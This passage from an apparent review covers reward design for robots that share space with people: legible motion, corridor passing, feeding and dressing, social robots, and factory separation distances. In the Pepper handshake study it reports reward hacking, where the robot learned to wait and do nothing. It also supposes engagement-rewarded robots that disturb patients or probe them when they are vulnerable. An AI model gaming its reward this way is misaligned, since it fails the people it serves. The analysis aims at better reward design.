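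The table compares a straight path with two that swing out to the right, by 0.5 m and 2.5 m at the halfway point. The robot moves forward at the same speed on all three. The legibility score uses the three moments shown, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

| | Straight | 0.5 m swing | 2.5 m swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right-hand door, a quarter of the way | 62% | 78% | 99% |
| Halfway | 73% | 88% | over 99% |
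| Three quarters of the way | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| Legibility score | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Path cost C | 8.5 | 9.2 | 25.2 |

An observer who wants to be 75 per cent sure before stepping out must wait until the robot has covered 55 per cent of the straight path, but only 21 per cent of the path with the modest swing. The modest swing roughly halves the predictability score. The wide swing takes the robot 2 m beyond the door before it turns back.

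### From a score to a reward term

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but the legibility score covers a whole path. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) therefore rewards each step with the probability of the true goal, computed from the current state and action alone. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) adds a legibility term with an adjustable weight to the ordinary reward. The method works with regions that bring reward rather than a single destination, so it also suits robots with no fixed endpoint. In a test on a coloured grid, the agent signalled its goal colour by avoiding cells of other colours.

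The legibility term needs a limit because moving further right in the lobby always raises the probability, so a robot that maximised legibility alone would swing wider and wider. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that this happens for any two goals with this cost. If the designer subtracts C from a weighted legibility score, the swing stops widening at some point, and the 2.5 m swing scores higher than the 0.5 m one only when the weight exceeds about 100. But a weight that works in one lobby may be too high in another where the doors are closer together.

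Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use a constraint, C ≤ β. With β at 10, the robot in the lobby can swing out by at most 0.75 m, however large the weight on legibility. They limit C because people stop reasoning as the model assumes when a robot behaves too strangely, and may decide that it is broken or going somewhere else.

To test this, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people online a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Each person saw one of seven paths and stopped the video when they recognised the goal. Measured legibility rose as β increased to 40 and then stopped rising. It did not fall significantly even at 320, which the researchers had not expected, but most people who saw that path had answered near the start. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident of the right goal at β = 40 than at 320. At 320, they were also more inclined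 to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

### When people expect something else

The observer model depends on C, and people may not share the designer's idea of efficiency. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people to judge straight and exaggerated reaches by a dot, a human and a two-armed robot called HERB. The exaggerated reach scored 6.75 for quick and correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the straight reach and 2.5 for random guessing. The straight reach matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically small, and for HERB, people did not expect the straight reach more than the exaggerated one.

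Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One expected the large hand to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, while another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. No single C fits all five answers. Still, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found signs that legible and predictable motion improved performance, trust and comfort in a physical task shared by a person and a robot.

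Choosing a path is harder with several observers, even if they all expect the same thing. In the lobby, a swing to the right is obvious to someone facing the robot but hard to see from the side. It also brings the robot closer to anyone standing on the right. Dragan and Srinivasa show a similar effect, where the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than people would expect. A designer could average the legibility score over everyone present, but a good average may still leave one person with a robot coming straight at them. If there were a third door in the middle, no swing would help show that the robot was heading there, because a swing to either side would suggest another door.

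### Showing which side the robot will take

In a corridor, a robot's destination is usually obvious and of little use to the person coming the other way. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide while a robot came towards them. Each person encountered five versions of the robot's planner: one with no legibility term, one with a term for showing the destination, and three with terms for showing which side the robot would pass on.

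To measure how early the conflict in each encounter was resolved, Goyal and colleagues computed how close the two would come if both kept their current velocities. They counted the conflict as resolved once this distance stayed above 0.8 m. The table gives the time from that moment to the closest approach.

| What the motion shows | Time in hand | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (1–9) |
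|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side that is already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the person seems less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side picked at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing (no legibility term) | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| The destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

The destination term did not help because the straight line down the hallway is already the clearest way to show which end the robot is heading for. Participants said that the version with this term ignored where they were. Showing which side the robot would pass on gave them about a second more time, even when the robot had picked the side at random and went against the usual passing side in about half of encounters. At least part of the gain therefore came from the early signal itself. Of the two versions that adapted to the person, only the one that reinforced the emerging side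 settled encounters clearly earlier than a random side did, but people rated both as more competent. Even with the best version, people did about three quarters of the avoiding.

Goyal and colleagues chose the timing measure after the experiment, and participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between versions. The participants were young, with an average age of 22, and the robot moved at only 0.33 m/s. An elderly patient meeting a cart at 2 m/s might need much more than an extra second.

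People in corridors are often looking at their phones. The planner's observer model has a parameter λ for inattention, which divides all the costs. If λ were 3 in the lobby example, the robot would have to be three times as far to the right to make the observer equally sure. In a second study, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people listen to a recording and answer questions about it on a phone while they walked. The two adaptive versions still settled conflicts earlier, with 2.35 and 1.78 seconds to spare, compared with 0.81 without legibility. But ratings of the robot no longer differed significantly, so a designer who relied on questionnaires would have missed the effect.

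### Revealing a mistake early

Legible motion can also show that a robot has misunderstood somebody. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot guesses which object the user wants and helps the user reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the user cannot tell which one the robot has guessed and has to keep steering.

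At each step the robot picks the action with the highest value of λL + Q. Q is minus the distance that would remain to the guessed object, and λ is here the weight on legibility. L compares how typical the action would be of a user who wanted the guessed object with how typical it would be of one who wanted the most easily confused alternative:

L = log P(action | guessed object) − log P(action | closest rival)

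L is log 4 = 1.39 if an action is four times as likely for the tissue as for the cup, and 0 if it is equally likely for both. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 on a physical arm, the legibility term helped users understand what the robot had guessed and reduced the effort they put into steering. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) lets a designer adjust the legibility of a reaching arm's motion, but has tested this only in simulation.

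How an arm moves also affects how people correct it, which matters if the robot learns from their corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm sorting coloured shapes. On its own, the arm would have succeeded in either 25 per cent of trials (the incompetent arm) or 75 per cent (the competent arm). With legible or predictable motion, people were more sensitive to the competent arm's mistakes than to the incompetent one's. They also tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent arm needed and to give the competent one corrections it did not need, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had expected. A learning algorithm that treats a lack of correction as approval would therefore wrongly count some of the incompetent arm's mistakes as correct.

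### Motion combined with explicit signals

A robot can also announce its next move. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people online videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Without a signal, people were right about 14 per cent of the time, roughly what they would get by guessing among the six answers. Leaning, crouching and similar body movements raised this to 44 per cent, lights to 58, speech to 82 and written text to 88.

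The comparison favours words, because the display showed text such as "TURNING LEFT" and the videos enlarged it. Words would do worse in a noisy ward or for a visitor who reads another language. Cohen and colleagues also had not optimised the body movements for legibility. More worryingly, people were no less confident when the signals conflicted than when there was no signal. A robot whose display shows left while its body leans right may therefore mislead people without making them more cautious.

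Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, put both kinds of communication into one reward. It has terms for the robot's progress and effort, the person's progress and effort, and safety, plus a fixed charge for every signal so that the robot does not pester people. The signals are vibrations on a wearable device that mean either "you first" or "robot first". To decide whether a signal is worth the charge, the planner predicts how the person will respond. It assumes that a signal fades from the person's mind, so that after t seconds the person believes it with probability

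(A × exp(−t/M) + 1) / (A × exp(−t/M) + 2)

With A = 8, for example, belief starts at 90 per cent, drops to 80 per cent after M seconds and 58 per cent after 3M, and gradually approaches 50 per cent. In simulation, the planner sent signals only when it was unclear who should go first.

Twelve people then crossed paths with a physical robot that was tested with three versions of the planner. The reward gave more weight to the person's progress in some trials, so the robot should yield, and more weight to the robot's progress in others.

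| | Motion and vibration | Motion only | Plain collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person went in front when the robot was yielding | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Person went in front when the robot was not yielding | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

Che and colleagues' reward contains no legibility term, yet the robot slowed down earlier to show that it was yielding, because its planner predicted that this would persuade the person to go first and so save the person effort. Motion did much less to show that the robot was not going to yield. Motion also worked less well for timid participants, who hung back, so the robot sometimes had no reason to slow down and they never saw it yield.

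### People who are hard to predict

The robot has to anticipate people too, and some of them are harder to anticipate than others. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger!*, trained a robot to keep further away from people who move erratically. In simulation, each pedestrian has a deviation ρ, the share of their movement that is random rather than following a standard collision-avoidance rule called ORCA. A separate network learns to estimate ρ from how a person has been moving. The reward then gives each person their own discomfort distance:

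discomfort distance = 1.0 × ρ + 0.2 m

The reward uses a distance of 20 cm for a person who follows the rule exactly and 70 cm for one with ρ = 0.5, the highest value in training. The original reward used 10 cm for everyone. Pohland and colleagues also tried larger fixed distances, but robots using them often ran out of time.

They tested four robots in 100 simulated scenes with up to 20 people, who followed three different rules, two of them absent from training.

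| Robot | Collisions | Trips that succeeded | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 153 | 74% | 17.0% |
| + erratic people in training | 39 | 85% | 13.5% |
| + estimates of ρ | 84 | 75% | 13.1% |
| + adjustable discomfort distance | 28 | 87% | 10.8% |

Collisions fell by 82 per cent overall, but training among erratic people alone cut them by 75 per cent. The estimates of ρ made results worse until the reward encouraged the robot to use them well. The adjustable distance helped more with personal space, especially in the hardest tenth of scenes, where the share of time the robot spent intruding on it fell from 47.6 to 31.3 per cent. Travel times hardly changed.

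"Erratic" here means departing from ORCA, which leaves out a lot of ordinary behaviour. When Pohland and colleagues put the policy on a small physical robot, it classed people who were standing still or had just stopped as unpredictable, because simulated pedestrians never stop. They did not test which groups get high values of ρ, but a child who darts about might, and so might someone who sways while walking or pauses every few steps on a walking frame. Some earlier methods sized the zone around a person by whether they looked like a child or an adult. Estimating ρ from movement avoids that label, but movement can still act as a proxy for age or disability.

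A child or an unsteady patient may need the extra room, but a narrow corridor may not have any. The robot in the 2.4 m corridor described earlier could pass a person at 35 cm at most, so it would lose reward for passing anyone whose ρ is above 0.15. It might then wait behind a patient with an unusual gait when it would have passed other people, or make that patient wait longer for a delivery. Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a distance works less well in tight spaces and suggest that the robot could change its speed instead. A pedestrian model that included people who stop, sway or use walking aids would also help, because the robot would no longer count such movement as a deviation.

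### Habits that a new policy can break

People get used to a robot whether or not its reward function accounts for them. Most of Che and colleagues' participants adapted to each version of the planner within a few trials. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched robots learn two tasks could tell which robot was improving faster, and formed views about what the robots wanted and knew. But Dragan and Srinivasa report that while practice helps people predict the motion of an arm that minimises a simple cost function, it helps much less when the cost function is unnatural.

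A revised reward can suddenly make what people have learned about a robot's motion wrong. Suppose a robot has always stopped for anyone who steps out 2 m ahead of it. After complaints about late deliveries, the designers raise the time penalty and retrain it, and it now stops only for people within 1 m. A newcomer might find the new policy just as easy to predict as the old one, but a nurse who has worked beside the robot for a year will step out at 1.5 m and expect it to stop. Retraining can cause this problem even when the reward stays the same. Vaglio and colleagues ran three learning algorithms on one reward, and the resulting robots yielded to very different degrees.

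A legibility term offers little protection when the robot's policy changes, because its observer model assumes that people expect efficient motion regardless of how the robot moved before. Designers could add a penalty for departing from the old policy in everyday encounters, but that would also preserve its faults. None of these studies shows how long people take to unlearn habits formed over months. Che and colleagues' participants adjusted quickly when the planner changed, but they had experienced the previous version for only 20 trials. They also had ten practice trials with each new version and learned after each one whether the robot had meant to yield, whereas hospital staff would have to work this out during real encounters in the corridor.

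## Rewards for healthcare, assistive and companion robots

A delivery robot loses reward for coming too close to people, but a robot that feeds, washes or dresses someone has to touch them. Its reward has to distinguish good contact from bad by where the robot touches, how hard and how fast. For robots that coach people or keep them company, no sensor can measure whether a conversation did somebody good, so designers often reward smiles or attention instead.

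### Scoring touch

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, gave researchers a common reward structure for physical help. Their simulator has six tasks: scratching an itch, washing someone in bed, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, and lifting an arm back onto the bed. The reward at each step is

reward = task reward − sum of (weight × cost)

The task reward for feeding rewards the robot for moving the spoon closer to the person's mouth and for getting food into it. Each task also uses whichever of seven penalties apply to it.

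| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm fast | 0.25 |
| Force anywhere other than the target, such as the mouth in feeding | 0.01 |
| High force near the target (above 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water) | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 |
| Force from clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

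If the force penalties are measured in newtons and the spill penalty in crumbs, a robot that presses on someone's cheek with 20 N loses 0.2 reward per step. At ten steps a second, half a second of this pressure is penalized as much as one spilled crumb. Erickson and colleagues call the penalties the person's preferences, but they set the weights themselves and gave every simulated person the same ones. A spill may also matter less to the person eating than to the carer who changes the sheets.

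When the simulated person held still, the best robot succeeded in 88 per cent of feeding trials, 24 per cent of washing trials and 8 per cent of arm-lifting trials. In arm lifting, the robots often used the thin edge of the tool, which pressed hard into the arm and greatly reduced their reward. This penalty was appropriate, but the robots did not learn a better method during training.

Erickson and colleagues then trained the simulated person along with the robot, on the same reward. Average success on the five tasks they repeated rose from 53 to 83 per cent, and success at washing rose from 24 to 81 per cent. The simulated patients learned to turn their arms to help because they were trained on the robot's reward, but a real patient may want the robot to stop.

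### From penalties to preferred ranges

The simulator in Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, builds on Assistive Gym and trains robots about 25 times faster, though it leaves out dressing because simulating cloth is slow. It adds a range of force and a range of speed that the person likes. Inside the range the robot gets the full preference score of 1, and outside it the score is

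exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where x is the force or speed, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 N, so c is 2.5 and w is 1. A touch of 1 N scores 0.32 and one of 4.5 N scores 0.14. Too light a touch therefore loses reward as well, which makes sense for an itch.

The drawback is that the score has almost reached its minimum of zero at 6 N, so pressing harder adds almost no further penalty. In the washing task, the task reward treats contact at any force above zero the same, so neither term would distinguish a wipe at 10 N from a shove at 100 N. That may be acceptable in a simulator for comparing learning algorithms, but a physical robot with this reward would need a separate limit on force.

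Hinckeldey and colleagues also subtract a small amount from the reward for every new contact after the first, to discourage poking. The same term would penalize a robot that lifts the sponge when someone flinches and then starts again.

To test whether a robot can serve people it has not met, researchers created 630 simulated people per task, with different preferences and disabilities. They trained robots with five of these people and tested the robots with the other 625. Scores fell sharply, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to unfamiliar preferences, even though each robot receives the person's preferences as an input. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing five training partners who all cared unusually strongly about speed. A larger or more typical training group reduced the drop in scores considerably.

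### Dressing a moving arm

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, took this kind of reward to a physical robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm. They trained the policy in simulation on arms that kept still, then refined it on 192 recorded trials with eight people who moved. The reward for the second stage is

reward = progress score − 0.1 × min(1, force / 8 N)²

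The penalty is 0.025 per step at a force of 4 N and 0.1 at 8 N, and it does not rise any further above 8 N. Hao and colleagues chose 8 N as the cutoff because 95 per cent of the forces in their data were below it. A separate rule ended the trial if the force passed 18 N. Ramirez and colleagues favour this mix of penalty and constraint, but between 8 and 18 N the robot gets no extra penalty for pulling harder.

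The progress score comes from a learned model, because a camera cannot directly measure how far up the sleeve is. Half of the model's training labels came from a vision-language model that compared pairs of images. The other half always ranked the later image as showing more progress, which is wrong whenever the sleeve has caught on something. In a small comparison with three people, policies trained on both kinds of label covered 87 per cent of the arm, compared with 77 per cent for policies trained on the time-based labels alone.

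In the main study, 12 people aged 21 to 39 put on two long-sleeved garments while they waved, scratched their heads, used a phone or made other movements. Of the 264 trials, 168 used the new policy, which covered 85 per cent of the arm on average. In the 48 trials that allowed a direct comparison with two older methods, participants typically agreed that the new policy used appropriate force and was comfortable, and they rated the older methods lower.

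One of the older methods predicts the force of each possible action and discards those above a threshold. In simulation, it covered 37 per cent of the upper arm, compared with 36 per cent for the same policy without the filter and 64 per cent for the new policy. Hao and colleagues attribute the older method's weak result to the moving arm, which made forces hard to predict, and the filter's ability to protect people depends on how accurate those predictions are.

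The new policy did worst when people lowered their arms, covering only 60 per cent. The sleeve hid the arm from the camera, and some participants pulled down hard on the garment. This weakness matters because many people who need help with dressing can't hold an arm up for long. The movements were meant to simulate tremors, spasticity and shifts in posture, but Hao and colleagues do not report that any participant had these conditions.

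Other studies have similar gaps. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) tested a caregiving robot on feeding and meal preparation with five people per task, aged 20 to 26. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) recruited ten adults with paralysis and asked them how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them, but left out feeding. *WAFFLE* (2025) is a small exception, in which two people with motor impairments ate with a feeding robot at home and tried different settings for how assertively it offered the next bite. In an earlier phase, participants had opened their mouths in anticipation, which made the robot stop.

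Some newer systems start from recorded human movement. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) adapts demonstrated movements to the person's arm, and performed better on progress and comfort than the methods it was compared with. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) applies demonstrations to washing.

A robot can be comfortable to use and still take over too much. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that people can feel that a fully autonomous assistant reduces their control over their own lives. None of the rewards above has a term for this loss of control. A robot that earns reward for moving a sleeve up an arm gets none for waiting while someone slowly puts their own hand into it.

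### The robot that learned to wait

Success in a conversation or greeting can't be measured as directly as force or how far a sleeve has moved up an arm. In *Show, Attend and Interact*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) put Pepper, a humanoid robot, in cafeterias, common rooms and a department entrance for 14 days. The robot could wait, look at someone, wave or offer a handshake. Using a touch sensor under a woollen glove, it received a reward of +1 for a completed handshake, −0.1 for a failed attempt and 0 for any other action.

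The penalty determines how confident this robot must be before it acts, as it does for the robot deciding whether to push through a crowd. With a penalty of K, and ignoring later rewards, offering a hand has a higher expected reward than waiting when the chance of success is above K / (1 + K).

Qureshi and colleagues trained the robot with five penalties.

| Penalty for a failed handshake | Chance of success needed |
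|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

The robot offered its hand repeatedly when there was no penalty and tended not to offer it when the penalty was high. Three volunteers judged from recorded scenes whether the robot's choices were right, and it did best with a penalty of 0.1.

High penalties also make it harder to learn when a handshake is welcome. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018), a robot that chose its actions at random succeeded in 17 per cent of its handshake attempts. At that rate, the average reward per attempt is 0.09 if the penalty for failure is 0.1, but −0.66 if the penalty is 1. With the higher penalty, a robot that starts out acting at random would therefore mostly learn to avoid handshakes.

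The 2018 study replaced the handshake reward with one for accurate prediction. A second network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow the robot's action. The robot got +1 if all three predictions were right, 0 if only some were, and −0.1 if none were. Qureshi and colleagues again tried penalties from 0 to 1, and volunteers again found the robot's behaviour most acceptable with a penalty of 0.1.

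With high penalties such as 1, the robot mostly waited and occasionally looked at people. Waving or offering a hand changes what people do next and makes their behavior harder to predict, whereas people the robot ignores usually carry on as before. Qureshi and colleagues describe the robot's waiting as hacking the reward. It resembles a robot freezing in a crowd, except that nobody was in the way and there was no danger to avoid.

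Even the best setting left a mismatch between the reward and the intended behavior. The published rule rewards accuracy whether or not anybody smiles, so a correct forecast that nothing will happen earns the full point. The trained robot collected only 66 points in 600 steps, far fewer than this reading of the rule would suggest, so the program may have counted differently. The robot also did not remember whom it had greeted, and it kept offering its hand to people who had just shaken it. They stopped responding after a few seconds. The volunteers judged single moments, each shown in eight images, which covered too little time to reveal this repetition.

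### Smiles, attention and minutes

Qureshi and colleagues treat smiles, eye contact and handshakes as signs of a good interaction. Other designers use engagement. *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025), for example, cites work on cognitive training that uses a person's engagement in the task as feedback for adapting the robot. These measures are easy to collect at every step, but each can rise without benefiting the person.

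Suppose a physiotherapy robot earns a point each time its patient smiles. The patient smiles ten times in an easy session and four times in one that stretches a stiff shoulder. The robot will learn to give easy sessions, which will leave the shoulder stiff.

Rewarding a companion robot for getting a patient's attention can conflict with the patient's autonomy. If the robot earns reward whenever the patient looks at it, it earns less when the patient turns to the window, and it can earn more by chirping or waving until the patient turns back. The robot is then rewarded for disturbing a patient who may want to be left alone.

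Session length is a poor reward because it undervalues quick help and doesn't distinguish benefit from over-reliance. At one point per minute, a breathing exercise that settles someone in five minutes earns 5 points, while a chat that keeps them awake for 40 minutes earns 40. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a randomised trial of a mental health chatbot that brought significant improvement. Users also talked to the chatbot like a friend and in the middle of the night, which Axelsson and colleagues see as a possible sign of over-reliance.

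Consent is also a problem, because people who feel bad may disclose more than they otherwise would choose to. Axelsson and colleagues cite a study in which people told a robot more about their personal lives when they felt stressed, lonely or low. A robot rewarded for engagement could learn to ask its most personal questions at those times.

### A universal social reward

*A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) proposes a single reward for all social robots. Kingsford argues that evolution equips infants with responses to faces and voices that let them learn social skills, and that a robot could learn from the same signals. The reward uses only simple, inborn cues because Kingsford hoped to avoid learned ones, which vary with culture, age and context.

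The core of the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = k₁ × (weighted emotions in the face) + k₂ × (weighted emotions in the voice)

Software estimates how strongly a person's face and voice show each of a set of basic emotions. The designer gives each emotion a weight in the reward, for example positive for happiness and negative for anger. Another component rewards interaction itself.

Kingsford tested the score on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube, each with a human label for how much reward a robot should get for causing the scene. The correlation between score and label was 0.49, so the score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the labels. It often misclassified lively scenes as angry or fearful, including a comedian's aggressive delivery. COVID restrictions prevented a test with robots.

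The emotional cues may be inborn, but the software learned to read them from face images found through Google and from voice recordings made largely by actors in laboratories, including 24 who spoke with a neutral North American accent. When tested on people it had not encountered before, the face model identified the right emotion 69 per cent of the time, and the best voice model did so about a third of the time. People also differ in how readily they smile at a machine, even if a smile means the same thing everywhere. Axelsson and colleagues cite research showing that people express depression differently depending on gender and culture, and that this may bias software for wellbeing robots.

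Illness and disability make the problem worse. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, a stroke can paralyse one side of it, and both can slur speech. Suppose two patients enjoy a song equally, but one has Parkinson's, and the software rates that patient's happiness at 0.2 and the other's at 0.8. If the rating for the patient with Parkinson's stays near 0.2 whatever the robot does, the robot cannot learn what that patient likes. Yet researchers are developing robot-led exercise for people with Parkinson's, among others.

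Another objection, which Kingsford anticipates, is that a grimace during a hard workout lowers the reward even if the person wants to continue. Kingsford replies that the workout leads to more good feeling later, so a robot that maximises its total reward would still encourage it. Discounting makes this doubtful. Even with a discount factor of 0.99999 per second, a benefit that arrives a week later counts for only 0.99999⁶⁰⁴⁸⁰⁰, or 0.24 per cent, of its value. The robot would also have to identify which of the week's events caused the good mood. Kingsford leaves open whether robots can learn this without extra reward terms.

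Kingsford warns that a robot could also raise its score by constantly surprising people or making them laugh nervously. In tests of the reward, Kingsford wants participants not to know that anyone is observing their reactions, because they would otherwise adjust them. That may give cleaner data, but a hospital could hardly do the same if it tells patients that a robot is learning from their faces.

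### Whose preferences the reward represents

Even a perfect measure of each person's feelings would not determine how much weight a robot's reward function should give them. When a robot helps a patient eat lunch, the patient may want to eat slowly, the carer may want clean sheets, and ward staff may want lunch finished. Leaving the carer aside, suppose the patient rates a slow meal 1 and a fast one 0.5, while the staff rate the slow meal 0.3 and the fast one 1. With equal weights, the slow meal scores 0.65 and the fast one 0.75, so the robot feeds the patient quickly. The slow meal wins only if the patient's rating has more than 58 per cent of the weight.

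Axelsson and colleagues explored such conflicts in workshops on robots that lead wellbeing exercises. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 attendees of a conference for women in computer science, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors did a short exercise with a robot, and the others watched a video of one.

Ownership mattered a great deal to the academics. One asked whether the robot would belong to an employer or only to a healthcare provider. The group said they would not use one if their employer could see the data. They worried that an employer might require them to use it, forcing them to "perform a type of wellness", and that it could be used to silence complaints. They seemed more willing to trust a healthcare provider, which already has duties of confidentiality. Wellness products fall into a grey area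 outside the strict rules for medical devices.

These fears apply directly to using affect as a reward. If an employer's robot is rewarded when employees smile, an exhausted employee has a reason to smile at it, and the reward then reinforces whatever the robot did as if it had helped. The employer sees the reward rise while the workload that caused the exhaustion stays the same.

The workshops were small. The participants were mostly highly educated, and Axelsson and colleagues did not recruit them as patients or carers. The results are better evidence of which questions people raise than of how common each view is. They provide little evidence about family carers who want a robot to keep a parent occupied, or patients who cannot easily say no.

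One way to protect a person's ability to refuse is to handle refusal separately from the reward. In Hao and colleagues' dressing study, a participant's request to stop ended the trial, no matter how far up the sleeve was. If refusal had been a penalty in the reward, enough progress could have outweighed it.

Axelsson and colleagues argue that people should be able to opt out of using a wellbeing robot without losing access to other support. A reward based on minutes of interaction gives the robot an incentive to persuade people who refuse, because a refused session adds no reward.

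## Rewards for robots that share factory and warehouse work

An assembly worker is less able than a patient to send a robot away. The robot brings parts for the worker to fit, and the employer counts the finished products. Designers therefore start with a reward for output and add terms for the worker's safety and comfort.

### Counting seconds and bent backs

Two common types of robot in this work are collaborative arms, which work beside a person with no fence between them, and mobile manipulators, which are arms on a mobile base. Their reward functions use five quantities.

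| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cycle time | Seconds from one finished piece to the next |
| Waiting time | Seconds the robot or the worker stands idle because of the other |
| Separation | Smallest distance between the robot and the worker |
| Contact force | How hard the robot presses on or hits the worker |
| Posture strain | How far the worker has to bend, reach or twist |

Posture strain is the hardest to measure. Ergonomists observe a worker, estimate the joint angles and convert them into points using one of two worksheets, RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment) or REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment). RULA scores run from 1 to 7 and REBA scores from 1 to 15, with higher scores for worse postures. Both use whole numbers, so a robot can improve a worker's posture by several degrees without changing the score, which makes the score difficult to learn from.

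*Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* (2026) turns the RULA thresholds into a smooth score from 0 to 1. The elbow factor is 1 in the middle of the range from 80 to 120 degrees and falls to 0 at either end. The total score multiplies five such factors for the shoulder, elbow and trunk. If each is 0.9, the total is 0.59. If one is 0, the total is 0, so a comfortable elbow can't make up for a bent back. The drawback is that when two joints are out of range, the score stays at 0 if the robot corrects only one of them.

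The designer also has to decide how much posture matters compared with output. Suppose a robot can put a box on a low table every 10 seconds, with a posture score of 0.2, or on a waist-high table every 12 seconds, with a score of 0.9. It earns 1 point per box and loses w × (1 − posture score). In an hour it earns

low table: 360 × (1 − 0.8w)

high table: 300 × (1 − 0.1w)

The low table earns the higher reward for any w below 0.23, and the worker then bends 360 times an hour. RULA and REBA rank postures, but they don't determine how many boxes a better posture is worth. Their full worksheets add points for frequent repetition, which a score based only on joint angles leaves out.

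### How far away the robot must stay

For separation, engineers have a formula. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots from 2016, requires enough distance for the robot to stop before an approaching person reaches it:

distance = human travel + robot travel while reacting + robot travel while braking + margins

The human keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so human travel is walking speed × (reaction time + braking time). One margin covers how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and two more cover errors in the measured positions of the human and the robot.

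In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to brake. The paper assumes that the person approaches at 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors, usually uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The table gives results for both speeds, assuming that the arm slows at a constant rate.

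| Part of the distance | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel in 0.23 s | 18.4 cm | 36.8 cm |
| Robot travel while reacting (0.3 × 0.08) | 2.4 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Robot travel while braking (0.3 × 0.15 / 2) | 2.25 cm | 2.25 cm |
| Reach before detection | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| Position errors | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Total | 35 cm | 53 cm |

The person's walking accounts for more than two thirds of the 53 cm. A faster arm needs more room mainly because it takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to approach. If this arm moved at 1 m/s and braked equally hard, it would take 0.5 seconds to stop and need a distance of 1.38 m.

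The arm in that paper moves as if virtual springs and dampers were acting on it. The damping pushes it away harder when a hand approaches quickly. The spring settings work much like the weights in a reward, and the researchers tuned them to help the arm keep its distance. They measured how long the arm spent closer than the formula allows. This measurement is useful for comparing settings, but in a factory the arm must stop when somebody gets too close, whatever the settings are.

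### What changed in 2025

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts. Separation monitoring now has its own clause, 5.14.5, and the distance formula is in Annex L. That annex is normative, so a company can't claim to meet the standard without following it. Annex N covers measuring contact force.

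ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists two functional safety classes for robots and a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. The old specification may not disappear for good, since Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that it will eventually become a separate standard.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the first part of the revision excludes healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, and applications involving mobile platforms. So a hospital cart or a dressing robot is outside its scope, and a mobile manipulator needs other standards to cover its driving.

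### Why the limit runs outside the reward

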